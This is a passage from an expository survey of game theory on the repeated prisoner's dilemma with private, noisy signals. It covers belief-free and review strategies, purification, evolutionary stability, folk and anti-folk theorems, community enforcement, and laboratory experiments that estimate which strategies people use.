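If each wrong signal has probability 0.05, so that one signal in ten is wrong as before, α must be at least 0.467 in the running example. With α at this minimum, each player scores 0.979. Part of the improvement over 0.955 arises because half of the errors now produce the third signal, which triggers no punishment.

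More importantly, a strong enough punishment can make up for impatience or noise. At δ = 0.3, generous tit-for-tat is no longer an equilibrium, but the new strategy still works if α is at least 1.4. Shigenaka and colleagues prove that no belief-free equilibrium gives two players a higher total payoff than the new strategy with the best choice of α. They also cover games in which the players do best by taking turns to cooperate.

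### Meeting in several markets

Firms often compete in many markets at once, and economists have long suspected that this helps them collude. With perfect monitoring and identical markets, meeting in many markets does not raise the profit firms can sustain in each one. Iwasaki and colleagues asked whether it could do so when each firm sees only private, noisy signals.

Two firms could use the two-state strategy separately in each market, scoring 0.955 per market in the running example. Iwasaki and colleagues instead combine the signals. They divide the markets into groups A and B and give each firm two states. In the first state, a firm cooperates in every market, and in the second, it defects only in group B. Each bad signal from group B makes a move to the second state a little more likely. Bad signals from group A have no effect unless every market in the group produces one at the same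 time, which sharply raises the probability of punishment.

A firm that sees one bad signal in group A therefore ignores it, which avoids most mistaken punishments. Cheating in a single market of group A can lead to punishment only if all the others also produce bad signals. That is least likely when the firm is cooperating in all the others, so the first defection is the most tempting. A punishment that deters it also deters cheating in several markets.

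With only two markets, this strategy never does better than treating them separately. In the running example it scores 0.869 per market. The score rises to 0.957 with four markets, two in each group, and to 0.964 with three markets in group A and seven in group B. If the firms are patient enough, they can enlarge group A further, and almost all the remaining loss then comes from group B. In the running example, at least about 30 per cent of the markets must stay in group B to maintain the incentives, which limits the score to just under 0.99 per market.

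## Whether belief-free equilibria are stable

In the running example, Bob keeps Ann indifferent by cooperating after about 63 per cent of bad signals. Any other percentage would give him the same score, but Ann would no longer be indifferent. The equilibrium therefore depends on Bob choosing that exact percentage, which he has no reason of his own to prefer.

### Private differences in payoffs

Bob's signals don't give him a reason to defect more often either. If errors are independent, he learns nothing about Ann's next move from a bad signal, yet he defects more often after one. Barton (2026), in *Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games*, calls such a signal a private sunspot, after the economists' term for an event that influences behaviour but has no bearing on payoffs.

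Barton proves that players ignore these signals when their payoffs are even slightly private. Suppose that in each round a small random amount, which only Ann sees, raises or lowers her payoff from cooperating. Bob's strategy otherwise makes her indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so she cooperates when the amount is positive and defects when it is negative, whether her last signal was good or bad. Bob then gains nothing by cooperating, so he always defects, and Ann's best reply is to defect too. If both players respond only to their last signal, constant defection is the only equilibrium, however small the random amounts are.

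The theorem also covers longer memories. With such payoffs, the players in any belief-free equilibrium must play a single-round Nash equilibrium in every round. Barton adds that other strategies may still come close to the original behaviour, but each player would then care about what the other had seen, as in the belief-based trigger. In an informal analysis of such strategies, noisier signals lead to milder punishment, the reverse of an earlier prediction. When signals are noisy, players must defect fairly often for a bad signal to be convincing evidence of defection, and they will only do so if the punishment is mild.

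Players might also respond to a bad signal because they dislike helping someone who seems to have cheated. Suppose the random amounts in the payoffs are spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, and cooperating after a bad signal feels worse by 0.02. Then there is an equilibrium in which both players cooperate after every good signal and about 62 per cent of bad ones, and almost always strictly prefer the action they take. A very small grudge can therefore sustain conditional cooperation when indifference cannot, provided that the grudge is large compared with the random variation in payoffs.

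### Purification and the length of memory

In 1973, John Harsanyi used private payoff differences to defend mixed strategies. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 14*, explains the idea with two people who want to meet but prefer different places. Each gets 2 from meeting at their own favourite, 1 from meeting at the other's and 0 if they miss each other. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite two thirds of the time. If each person's payoff from one of the places varies slightly, and only that person knows by how much, then each almost always has a strict preference, and the choice looks random only to the other person. As the variation shrinks, the frequency with which each goes to their own favourite approaches two thirds. Theorists then say that the equilibrium can be purified. Harsanyi's theorem applies to almost all finite games played once.

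Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, asked whether this defence works for Ely and Välimäki's strategies. They assumed perfect monitoring and gave each player an independent private payoff shock in every round. In the equilibria they studied, players remember only the previous round. For almost all distributions of the shocks, no such equilibrium is the limit of equilibria with one-round memory in the games with shocks. But if players in those games can remember the whole history, every completely mixed equilibrium is such a limit.

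An equilibrium is completely mixed if both actions have a positive probability after every history. A version of generous tit-for-tat that cooperates 80 per cent of the time after a good signal can be completely mixed. The most cooperative version is not, because it always cooperates after a good signal. Barton points out that, under perfect monitoring, some cooperation can survive private payoff shocks even if players remember only one round, but their behaviour then depends on how the shocks are distributed, however small they are.

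Pei uses a model of gifts between generations, which he credits to Bhaskar, to show why short memories cause problems. Each person can give part of their income to the person before them and hopes to receive something later from the person after them. Grim trigger can sustain generosity if everyone sees all past gifts, and a mixed strategy can sustain it even if each person sees only the previous gift. Under this strategy, a person whose predecessor gave too little gives nothing with a probability that makes being mean no better than being generous.

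Small private payoff shocks destroy this arrangement. Suppose Carol sees that Bob was mean to Ann. Dan, who comes next, will see only what Carol gives, so his treatment of her can't depend on whether Bob deserved to be punished. With a private shock to her payoff, Carol therefore almost always strictly prefers one action, whatever Bob did. Bob then has no reason to give, and in every equilibrium nobody gives anything. The argument requires a last person who can see each action, so it doesn't apply when memory is unlimited.

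In a related result, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2010) prove that in games of perfect information, the only equilibria with bounded memory that can be purified are Markov equilibria, in which players ignore any part of the past that no longer affects payoffs. For private signals, Heller cites a 2012 theorem by Marcin Pęski. It shows that with finite memory, smooth payoff shocks and infinitely many signals that are connected in a suitable way, players can only play one-round equilibria.

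### How a few defectors can take over

The evolutionary objection applies even when payoffs stay fixed. In *Instability of Belief-Free Equilibria*, Heller (2017) imagines a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play the repeated game, and more successful strategies gradually become more common. Everyone uses the equilibrium strategy at first, and then a small group tries a different one.

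Newcomers disappear if they do worse against the original players than the original players do against each other. But many newcomers do as well against a belief-free strategy as the original players do, so the outcome depends on how each type does against newcomers. An equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if the original players do strictly better in those meetings, and neutrally stable if they do at least as well.

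Suppose that everyone in the running example uses generous tit-for-tat and a few newcomers always defect. The row player's scores are as follows.

| | Against generous tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat | 0.955 | −0.251 |
| Constant defection | 0.955 | 0 |

The defectors score as well against the original, generous players as those players do against each other. When two defectors meet, each gets 0, while a generous player who meets a defector gets −0.251. If 1 per cent of the population defects, the defectors' average score is only 0.0025 higher, but this advantage grows as they spread. Eventually everyone defects and scores 0. Constant defection is evolutionarily stable, so nobody can then gain by returning to cooperation alone.

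Heller's general proof uses the fact that the set of optimal actions in each round of a belief-free equilibrium does not depend on history. The newcomers play a one-round equilibrium of the game in which only those actions are allowed. They score the same as the original players against the original population, and do at least as well against each other as the original players do against them. So the only belief-free equilibria that can be evolutionarily stable are trivial ones, in which players play a one-round equilibrium in every round, whatever has happened before.

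For almost all payoffs, the other belief-free equilibria also fail neutral stability as long as signals carry some information about actions. In games where newcomers have no better fixed action, they can use actions and signals from an earlier round to correlate their later choices, which raises their payoff when they meet each other.

Neutral stability is arguably too strict a test. The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time, and it fails the test even though it is a sensible prediction of average behaviour. Heller therefore proposes a much weaker test, which an equilibrium fails only if a series of successful invasions can lead from it to an evolutionarily stable strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, every belief-free equilibrium except constant defection fails even this test. If defection is optimal only in some rounds, newcomers who defect in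 just those rounds can take over first. Players who always defect can then replace them, because the newcomers' behaviour doesn't depend on what anyone has done.

The belief-based equilibria of Bhaskar and Obara are also unstable, because a player is willing to start with permanent defection in each of the interleaved games. Heller notes that these equilibria can be purified in Harsanyi's sense, so a purifiable equilibrium can still be vulnerable to defectors.

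If everyone were slightly harsher, cooperating after 60 per cent of bad signals instead of 63, they would score 0.949 against each other. A defector would score only 0.917, so defectors could not spread, but someone who always cooperated would score 0.951. Unconditional cooperators could therefore spread, and defectors could exploit them once they were common.

Heller leaves open whether any strategy can make cooperation stable when private signals are independent. He suggests that the answer may come from methods he had developed with Erik Mohlin for a related problem, in which people meet a new partner each round and observe some of that partner's past actions. In *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), Heller and Mohlin find that when g = ℓ, many strategies can support cooperation, including some that resemble belief-free ones, but only defection is evolutionarily stable. When ℓ is larger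 than g and players observe a single past action, cooperation can be part of an equilibrium that persists when a few people have fixed habits, if and only if g is less than 1.

### When players do not know the discount factor exactly

Bob's strategy can keep Ann indifferent between cooperating and defecting at only one discount factor. If he tunes it to δ = 0.9, Ann's net gain from cooperating in a round is 0.397δ − 0.357, which is zero at δ = 0.9, about 0.02 at δ = 0.95 and about −0.02 at δ = 0.85. She would therefore always cooperate if she were slightly more patient and always defect if slightly less.

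The Blackwell equilibria of Cavounidis, Takahashi and colleagues avoid this problem, because they must remain equilibria at every sufficiently high discount factor. This requirement is useful because players may not know how long a relationship will last, and the members of a firm or a government may differ in patience. Under perfect monitoring it rules out little. Grim trigger still meets it in the running example, because cooperating is strictly better at every δ above 0.26.

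When private signals are independent, only constant defection meets the requirement. The proof starts from Matsushima's argument that any other outcome requires a player to be indifferent between actions at some point. The difference in payoff between two actions is a power series in the discount factor δ, with one term for each round. If the difference is zero throughout a range of δ, every term must be zero, including the term for the current round. But in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round, so that term can't be zero.

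Hawk-dove shows what is special about the prisoner's dilemma. Two doves get 4 each, two hawks get 0, and a hawk who meets a dove gets 5 while the dove gets 1. If the partner plays each action half the time, both actions yield 2.5 in that round, however patient the players are. With an error rate of 0.1, the players can choose dove in odd rounds and respond to their signals in even ones. A player who saw "hawk" then plays hawk, and one who saw "dove" plays hawk with probability 4/9. If both played dove in the odd round, each plays hawk exactly half the time in the next. Anyone who plays hawk in an odd round is likely to face a hawk in the next, which deters them whenever δ is at least 18/23, or about 0.78.

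These results depend on independence, which Cavounidis and colleagues call "special and admittedly non-generic". They also leave open which equilibria would survive if players had random payoff shocks as well as an uncertain discount factor.

### What supports belief-free strategies

Belief-free strategies remain simple to follow, and the same probabilities work whether signals are private or public. Heller cites a 2013 result by Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi that, in general, only belief-free equilibria are robust to small changes in how players monitor each other. He argues that this result and his own theorem together suggest that constant defection is the only outcome of the prisoner's dilemma that withstands small changes in both monitoring and opponents' behaviour.

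Even the robustness to monitoring has limits. Compte and Postlewaite (2010) report in *Plausible Cooperation* that Ely and Välimäki's construction does not survive random changes in the monitoring structure. A similar problem arises in the running example if Bob's error rate varies between 0.05 and 0.15 and only Ann can tell which it is. If he keeps the intensity suited to 0.1, she will cooperate when the rate is 0.05 and defect when it is 0.15.

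A designer can build an agent that always follows the prescribed mix, so that one player no longer needs a reason to randomise correctly. But the agent's partner still gets 0.955 whatever the partner does, while the agent's own score ranges from −0.251 against a constant defector to 1.012 against an unconditional cooperator. If the designer made the agent slightly harsher, so that it cooperated after only 60 per cent of bad signals, the partner would strictly prefer to cooperate in every round. This works only if the partner trusts that the program will stay the same, because the designer could score 1.357 against an unconditional cooperator by switching the agent to constant defection.

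Players can have strict incentives without such a commitment when their signals are sufficiently correlated. Kandori's version of tit-for-tat, for players who tend to receive opposite signals, is a strict equilibrium and therefore evolutionarily stable. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2023) develops another way to give players strict incentives when they can exchange messages.

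### Limiting the strategies people can choose

Compte and Postlewaite argue that the usual theory gives players far too many strategies. If a couple take turns cooking and each can make an effort or not, there are about a billion possible histories after a month. Nobody could remember them all or learn the best response to each from experience. Players would also need to know how their own conduct affects signals that only their partner sees.

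In their model, a player is in one of a few mental states, such as normal or upset. Good and bad signals move the player between states, and the player controls only what to do in each state. With two states and two actions, there are four simple strategies, including cooperating when normal and defecting when upset, and people could plausibly learn which works best.

The payoffs have the same form as in the running example, with g equal to ℓ. For cooperation to work, an upset player must prefer defecting to being exploited, and the pair must be able to return to cooperation after a breakdown. Compte and Postlewaite first let an occasional public signal return both players to cooperation. Without that signal, the pair can recover if one player leads and the other follows, or if good signals calm an upset player more strongly than bad signals upset a normal one.

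The restriction on strategies rules out many deviations that would otherwise have to be unprofitable for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Richer strategies can raise the level of cooperation for particular payoffs and signals, but they can also narrow the range of conditions under which cooperation is an equilibrium. Compte and Postlewaite acknowledge that cooperation is not always possible in their model. When it is, there is also an equilibrium without cooperation, and they do not explain which one people will reach.

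Jehiel and Samuelson (2021), in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*, simplify players' beliefs instead. Their players learn from a record of earlier games that shows actions but not signals, and group the record's histories into a small number of classes. Jehiel and Samuelson give conditions under which such players can sustain cooperation and earn high payoffs.

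## Long reviews, folk theorems and large groups

Generous tit-for-tat loses 0.045 per round in the running example, however patient the players are, because it responds to every bad signal separately. Players can lose less by judging several rounds together. This also lets them cooperate when signals are much noisier, if they are patient enough.

### How a review works

A player who uses a review strategy divides the game into blocks of equal length. Within a block, the player takes the same action in every round and counts the bad signals about the partner. If the count exceeds a threshold, the player may defect throughout the next block. Otherwise, the player cooperates throughout it. Roy Radner introduced such strategies in 1985 for an employer who reviews an agent's results.

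In the running example with independent errors and blocks of five rounds, Bob fails Ann if he sees two or more bad signals in a block, and after a failure he defects through the next block with probability 0.49. Ann fails 8 per cent of the time if she cooperates throughout, and almost always if she defects throughout, in which case the punishment exactly cancels her gain. Defecting in only some rounds is worse than either. For example, a single defection in the first round gains her 0.357 but lowers her later payoffs by 0.372. If both players use this rule, they are in equilibrium at δ = 0.9, and each scores 0.968, compared with 0.955 for generous tit-for-tat.

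Longer blocks reduce the loss further but require more patient players. The table lists rules of the same kind for the running payoffs, with the smallest discount factor at which each works.

| Error rate | Rounds in a block | Bad signals needed to fail | Cooperators who fail | Smallest δ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.33 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 8% | 0.88 | 0.968 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 17 | 2% | 0.992 | 0.992 |
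| 0.4 | 1,000 | 426 | 5% | 0.9993 | 0.981 |

At an error rate of 0.4, generous tit-for-tat fails at every discount factor. But if a player repeats the same action for a thousand rounds, their partner can still tell quite reliably which action it was by counting the bad signals. A cooperator produces about 400 and a defector about 600, with a standard deviation of about 15.

Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, used reviews to prove a folk theorem for the two-player prisoner's dilemma with independent signals. The signals can be arbitrarily inaccurate, as long as their probabilities differ depending on whether the partner cooperates or defects. In the 2001 version, Matsushima also stated that the result holds even if players do not know how accurate their partner's signals are.

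The proof combines reviews with belief-free incentives. At the start of each block, Ann is indifferent between cooperating and defecting throughout, so she is willing to reward or punish Bob as her review of him requires. She must also not want to mix the two actions within the block. Matsushima (2002) explains in *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts* how the threshold prevents this. It is above the number of bad signals that a cooperator expects, so few cooperators fail, but close enough that one more bad signal has a reasonable chance of changing the result. In the 100-round review, a single defection raises the chance of failure by only 1.4 percentage points. But failing loses her as much as she would gain by defecting in every round of the block, so this small increase is enough to deter her.

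Because g = ℓ in the example, Bob can use the same threshold whether he is cooperating or defecting. Matsushima's general strategy uses a much stricter review during a punishment block. Even one bad signal from the partner leads to another block of defection, but if there are no bad signals, cooperation may resume.

Because the players' signals are independent, Ann learns nothing during a block about how many bad signals Bob has counted, so she never has a reason to revise the plan she made at the start.

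### When a player can guess the count

Suppose instead that the errors in the five-round review have a correlation of 0.7. Ann has cooperated in the first four rounds and is deciding what to do in the fifth.

If she has seen four good signals, she is 89 per cent sure that Bob has seen no bad ones. A single bad signal would not make her fail the review, so she can probably defect safely. If she has seen four bad signals, she is 94 per cent sure that he has already seen at least two. She has probably failed, and cooperating now would not help. Defecting gains her 0.357 in either case, but lowers her expected later payoffs by 0.21 after the good signals and 0.11 after the bad ones, compared with 0.57 if errors were independent. She therefore defects, and Bob would do the same, so the review no longer works.

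Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, gives the example of a year-long review. A good signal appears on 60 per cent of days if the partner cooperates and 30 per cent if they defect, so a cooperator expects about 219 good days. Bob can't punish Ann if he has counted, say, 250 good days, because a standard that strict would trigger too many punishments. But if Ann's signals are correlated with Bob's and she infers from them in November that he has already counted 250, she has no reason to cooperate in December.

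Public signals make the problem worse because both players can follow the count exactly. Radner, Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin obtained a negative result in 1986 for partnerships with public signals. Matsushima showed that reviews can still work when signals are correlated, if a player counts only events about which the partner's signals carry no information. Game theorists had long expected reviews to fail whenever signals were correlated.

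Matsushima's example is two firms that set prices in secret and see only their own sales. A boom raises both firms' sales and a recession lowers them, so each firm can infer something about the other's sales from its own. But a firm can assign each sales level its own probability of counting as a bad month. With enough sales levels, it can choose these probabilities so that a bad month is equally likely in a boom and a recession, yet more likely when the rival cuts its price. With two prices and two states of demand, four sales levels are almost always enough. Matsushima concluded, against Stigler, that secret price cuts need not undermine a cartel even if the firms never communicate.

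### From accurate signals to almost any signals

The prisoner's dilemma is an easy case because one action rewards the partner and the other punishes. In 2006 Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski proved a folk theorem for general games with almost perfect private signals by dividing play into blocks of several rounds. A block lets players reward and punish in ways that a single action cannot. Each player has a generous plan and a harsh plan for the whole block, and both are optimal at its start whatever the others have seen. Players use their actions in some rounds to tell each other which plan they have chosen. In 2009 Hörner and Olszewski proved a folk theorem for almost-public signals.

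In *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence*, Yamamoto (2012) no longer requires signals to be accurate but still assumes they are conditionally independent. Yamamoto proves a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with any number of players. For other games, Yamamoto calculates which payoffs belief-free review strategies can reach when players are very patient, and this set is often too small for a full folk theorem.

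In a game with more than two players, a player's opponents must agree on whether to reward or punish her, so Yamamoto's strategies set aside some blocks in which players communicate through their actions. Because signals are noisy, Ann and Bob may read Carol's message differently and fail to coordinate if she behaves inconsistently during such a block. This could benefit her, so Ann and Bob use further blocks to agree on what she communicated.

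Yamamoto's theorem also holds if signals are slightly correlated, but each player's signals must statistically distinguish every combination of the other players' actions. In a group of ten with two actions each, the other nine players' actions can combine in 512 ways, so each player needs at least 512 different signals.

*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) removed both restrictions for two players. Its theorem covers almost all signal structures in which each player has enough possible signals, even if the signals are inaccurate or correlated, and the players need neither messages nor a shared lottery. An earlier manuscript with the same title (Sugaya, 2011) treated any number of players. Its proof for the two-player prisoner's dilemma requires at least six signals per player, so it does not cover the running example, which has only two, when errors are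 correlated.

The manuscript deals with the November problem by splitting a long block into several shorter reviews. If Bob counts unusually many good signals in one of them, he stops monitoring Ann for the rest of the block. She should then defect, and he reduces her payoff in later blocks by a fixed amount so that she gains nothing overall from the change. At the end of each short review, he sends her a noisy message about whether he is still monitoring.

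The noise in the messages prevents an endless chain of inference between the players. If Ann changed her behaviour whenever her own signals suggested that Bob's count was high, her actions would reveal what she had inferred. Bob would try to read them, she would try to work out what he had read, and so on. With noisy messages, a player who sees the partner do something unexpected attributes it to a misunderstood message and does not revise any other belief. Ann usually ignores the message, because her own signals from the whole review are stronger evidence. When she relies on a wrong message, Bob has almost certainly received a private warning of the error, and he then makes her indifferent among all her actions.

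These strategies are at first only approximately optimal. To make them exactly optimal, the players report their histories at the end of the block and slightly adjust each other's later payoffs. Sugaya first lets players exchange messages directly and then shows how they can send the same messages through their actions.

### What the folk theorems leave open

A folk theorem states that some discount factor below 1 is high enough, but it usually doesn't specify which one. In Sugaya's manuscript, each short review lasts (1−δ)^(−1/2) rounds, which is about three rounds at δ = 0.9. A review of 100 rounds requires δ = 0.9999, which corresponds to a game that lasts 10,000 rounds on average. The full block is longer than a single review because it contains several reviews and the rounds used for messages.

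Like other folk theorems, these do not show which equilibrium players will reach or how two players would find a cooperative one. Both would have to use the same timetable of blocks and messages and know the probability of each signal. Even describing the strategies takes a lot of work, and the manuscript and its supplement run to 53 sections.

Review strategies are unstable in the same way as simpler belief-free strategies. In the five-round example, someone who always defects scores 0.968 against a player who uses the review, exactly what two review players score against each other. A few defectors could therefore spread, as they do among players of generous tit-for-tat.

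*An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games* (Pęski 2012) reaches the opposite conclusion from the folk theorems by limiting what players can remember. In this theorem, which Heller cites, players sort their histories into a finite number of classes. When they also face private payoff shocks and infinitely many signals that shade into one another, only one-round equilibria remain, whatever the discount factor.

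Suppose a firm sorts its past sales into "good" and "bad" and then decides whether to cut its price. A private shock to its costs also affects the decision, so within each class the firm cuts its price when the shock exceeds some cut-off. Two sales figures just either side of the border between the classes imply almost the same beliefs about the rival, so the best cut-off is almost the same for both. But the firm uses only one cut-off for each class, so the two classes must share it. Past sales then have no effect on whether the firm cuts its price, and the rival has no reason to cooperate.

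The result depends on every assumption. If there are finitely many signals or memory is unlimited, some games have equilibria in which players respond to the past. Without payoff shocks, Ely and Välimäki's strategies work. Signals must also shade into one another, which rules out public signals and, generally, independent ones. The order of events matters too, because if the firm learns its next cost shock together with its sales figure, it can consider both before sorting them, and the latest figure may then affect its behaviour.

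Pęski also proves an approximate version for players whose memory has a fixed number of classes. It covers some cases with finitely many signals, if neighbouring signals imply similar beliefs. Finer signals then push play closer to one-round equilibria, whereas in most of the literature more signals make more outcomes possible.

Any finite set of signals has an infinite, connected set arbitrarily close to it, so the signals alone do not settle which kind of theorem better fits a real market. Memory and private variation in payoffs matter at least as much. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall*, by Mailath and Olszewski, shows that limited memory does not by itself rule out cooperation. It proves a folk theorem for players who remember only a limited number of past rounds, when signals are both almost perfect and almost public. If players summarise the past coarsely and their costs vary from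 month to month, Pęski's assumptions seem more realistic than Sugaya's, which include unlimited memory and fixed payoffs.

### Contagion in groups

In a large group, members may see their own dealings clearly and know nothing about anyone else's. In the standard model, N players split into random pairs every round and play the prisoner's dilemma. Each player sees exactly what their partner did but not who their partner is, so a victim cannot single out the cheat later or warn others.

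Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that such a group can still cooperate. Each member cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against everyone forever. After one defection, the victim starts defecting too, and the number of defectors roughly doubles each round until it includes most of the group. Theorists call this a contagion strategy. Members punish everyone because they can't identify the original defector.

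Suppose 100 players use contagion strategies in the running example, with no errors. A player who starts to defect collects 1.357 from each partner who is still cooperating, but after about nine rounds almost nobody still cooperates. The defector scores about 0.65, compared with 1 for cooperating.

The punishment takes roughly log₂ N rounds to come back to the player whose defection started it, so with a fixed δ, a large enough group cannot deter defection. In the example, the limit at δ = 0.9 is about 9,000 players. But the delay grows only with the logarithm of N, so a little more patience supports a much larger group, and at δ = 0.99 the limit exceeds any real population. Wolitzky states the condition as (1−δ) log N → 0, which means that players must discount very little over the time the contagion takes to spread.

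Patience creates a different problem, because a patient player who sees a defection may prefer not to spread it. In the group of 100, suppose Ann meets a defector in the first round. If she cooperates once more before she starts to defect, she gives up 0.357 but delays the collapse of cooperation by about four tenths of a round. That delay is worth about 0.33 to her at δ = 0.9 and 0.54 at δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.99 she therefore keeps cooperating for a while, and the threat to spread the defection is no longer credible.

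Glenn Ellison solved this problem in 1994 by making the punishment milder. If the threat is just strong enough to make a player indifferent about starting a contagion, the player strictly prefers to defect once someone else has started one, because less cooperation is left to protect. The group can make the punishment milder by using a public lottery that occasionally restarts cooperation, or by dividing the relationship into interleaved games, as Sekiguchi later did for two players. According to a lecture from Northwestern University (2023), Ellison's lottery version works for all positive g and ℓ, and sufficiently patient players can do without the lottery.

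It also withstands occasional mistakes, as long as they are rare enough for the size of the group. If each of 100 players defects by mistake with probability 0.1, only about one round in 38,000 passes without a mistake. Wolitzky points out that Ellison's theorem fixes the number of players and then lets the error rate shrink towards zero. The theorem therefore does not cover large groups in which somebody makes a mistake in most rounds.

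*Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* studies a version in which a failure leads to punishment only some of the time. When players expect to interact for long enough, a simple formula gives their welfare, which falls as the noise or the gain from defection rises. This version is the best equilibrium in which matched partners never settle for an outcome when they could, at that point, sustain another that is better for both.

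Contagion works less well when some members always defect, since even one of them can keep restarting it. In a separate article in *Theoretical Economics*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) give an anti-folk theorem for large populations that may include people who always take the same action. The theorem holds even though everyone can recognise everyone else.

Contagion also depends on the fact that, in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating whatever the partner does. In other games, a player who has seen a deviation may not want to start punishing while most of the group is still cooperating. Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz extended contagion to a wider class of games in 2019 by having players delay punishment until a time that everyone can work out from the calendar.

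In 2020 Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky proved a full folk theorem for anonymous groups. At certain times, one designated member defects for many rounds while everyone else cooperates. The others expect to meet a defector at a known rate, so they can detect a second defector statistically. Wolitzky notes that the strategies are complex and require extremely patient players. He thinks cooperation among completely anonymous players is unrealistic in a very large population, and points out that people on platforms such as Uber and Airbnb have records of their past behaviour.

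### When one player barely affects the signals

In many large groups nobody sees an individual's action clearly. Members may see only a total, such as the amount of fish left in a lake. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, show how little repetition can then achieve. They borrow a condition from computer science called differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published statistic. Here it limits how much one player's action can affect the signals. If a player changes action, the probability of any event E may change from P′(E) to P(E) only within the limits

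e^(−κ)P′(E) − γ ≤ P(E) ≤ e^κ P′(E) + γ,

where κ and γ are small.

With one-round payoffs between 0 and 1, no player in any equilibrium can gain more from a deviation in a single round than

δ/(1−δ) × (κ + γ).

A player's future score also lies between 0 and 1. A deviation changes the probabilities of the signals by at most about κ + γ, so it can lower the expected future score by at most about that amount. If the temptation in a round is larger than this allows, no future punishment can outweigh it. With private signals, play in every round must be close to a correlated equilibrium of the single-round game, one in which players may condition their actions on correlated private information.

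Suppose each player gains 0.2 by shirking, whatever the others do, and δ is 0.9. Everyone sees the share of the group that worked, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With 100 players, the bound rules nothing out. With 1,000, it limits each player's probability of working to about 36 per cent, whatever signals the group has seen, and with 100,000 the limit is about 0.4 per cent. Earlier results by Edward Green and Hamid Sabourian described what happens as groups grow without limit, whereas Pai and colleagues give a bound for any group size.

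The theorem is consistent with the results on contagion. When signals are private, its condition applies to everyone's signals taken together. Under random matching, one person always sees exactly what a given player did. In the lake example, no one does, and the fish stock reveals less about each person as more people fish. A large anonymous group can therefore sustain cooperation through contagion if someone clearly sees each action, but not if the only evidence is a noisy total to which each member contributes very little.

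## Laboratory experiments with people

Researchers study how people play these games in the laboratory, mostly with students who play for money. Each game has a fixed probability of ending after each round, and the probability that it continues serves as the discount factor. When a game ends, the computer randomly forms new pairs for the next one.

### The same game with three kinds of monitoring

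The running example comes from the experiment that Aoyagi and colleagues ran at New York University. They kept the payoffs (including their random component), the discount factor and the lengths of the games the same, and varied only what people could see. In one treatment, 66 people saw their partner's actions. In another, 68 people saw the noisy signals about both players, and in the third, 72 people saw only the signal about their partner. After each game, both players saw everything that either had done and observed.

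These were the results in the last four games of each session:

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Both players chose the same action | 72.2% | 71.2% | 66.0% |

People with private signals cooperated as often as people who saw each other's actions. Their first-round cooperation rate was also well above what earlier experiments would predict for a single round with the same payoffs. After the first round, the two players chose the same action about 12 percentage points more often than if they had chosen independently, although they had no shared record.

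The differences between treatments are less certain. Over all rounds, cooperation was significantly higher under public than under perfect monitoring, but cooperation under private monitoring did not differ significantly from either. With only four sessions per treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Because g = ℓ, the average payoff equals the cooperation rate. People with private signals earned about 0.46, less than half of the 0.955 that generous tit-for-tat would have given them. But people under perfect monitoring also earned only 0.46, though two grim-trigger players would have earned 1, and noise can't explain that shortfall. In both treatments, more than a third of people defected in the first round, before they had seen any signal.

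These figures come from the 2015 working paper. In the abstract of the 2019 article, Aoyagi and colleagues again report that people cooperated in every treatment and used more complex and more lenient strategies when monitoring was noisy. They no longer mention an earlier finding that people forgave less under private than under public monitoring. The 2015 estimates gave that finding little support. The shares of forgiving strategies were 45 and 53 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

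### Inferring strategies from choices

Experimenters see what people choose but not the rules they follow. A person who defects after a bad signal could be using tit-for-tat, grim trigger or no rule at all. Most researchers estimate how common each rule is with the strategy frequency estimation method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette developed in 2011.

The researcher first lists candidate strategies. The method assumes that each person follows one of them in every game but sometimes makes a mistake. Let β be the probability of choosing the action that the strategy prescribes. If strategy s correctly predicts m of person i's choices and gets n wrong, the probability of those choices under s is

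Pᵢ(s) = βᵐ(1−β)ⁿ.

The researcher then finds the value of β and the population shares φ(s) that maximise

Σᵢ ln[Σₛ φ(s)Pᵢ(s)].

Suppose that β is 0.85 and that, of someone's 40 choices, 36 match tit-for-tat and 30 match grim trigger. The choices are (0.85/0.15)⁶, or about 33,000, times as probable under tit-for-tat as under grim trigger. A few dozen choices can therefore distinguish two strategies if the strategies predict different actions often enough.

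Researchers have used the method to recover known strategies from simulated data. When Dal Bó and Fréchette asked people to state their strategies directly, the most popular ones matched the method's estimates. But the method can't detect a strategy that is missing from the list.

Aoyagi and colleagues used fifteen candidates and estimated these shares:

| Strategy | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
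| Always defect | 31.4% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Always cooperate | 2.4% | 19.6% | 3.2% |
| Tit-for-tat | 17.6% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Grim trigger | 11.7% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Grim trigger that waits for two or three bad signals in a row | 6.9% | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| Tit-for-tat that waits for two or three bad signals in a row | 26.3% | 34.5% | 12.3% |
| Running count of good and bad signals | 0% | 11.4% | 19.5% |

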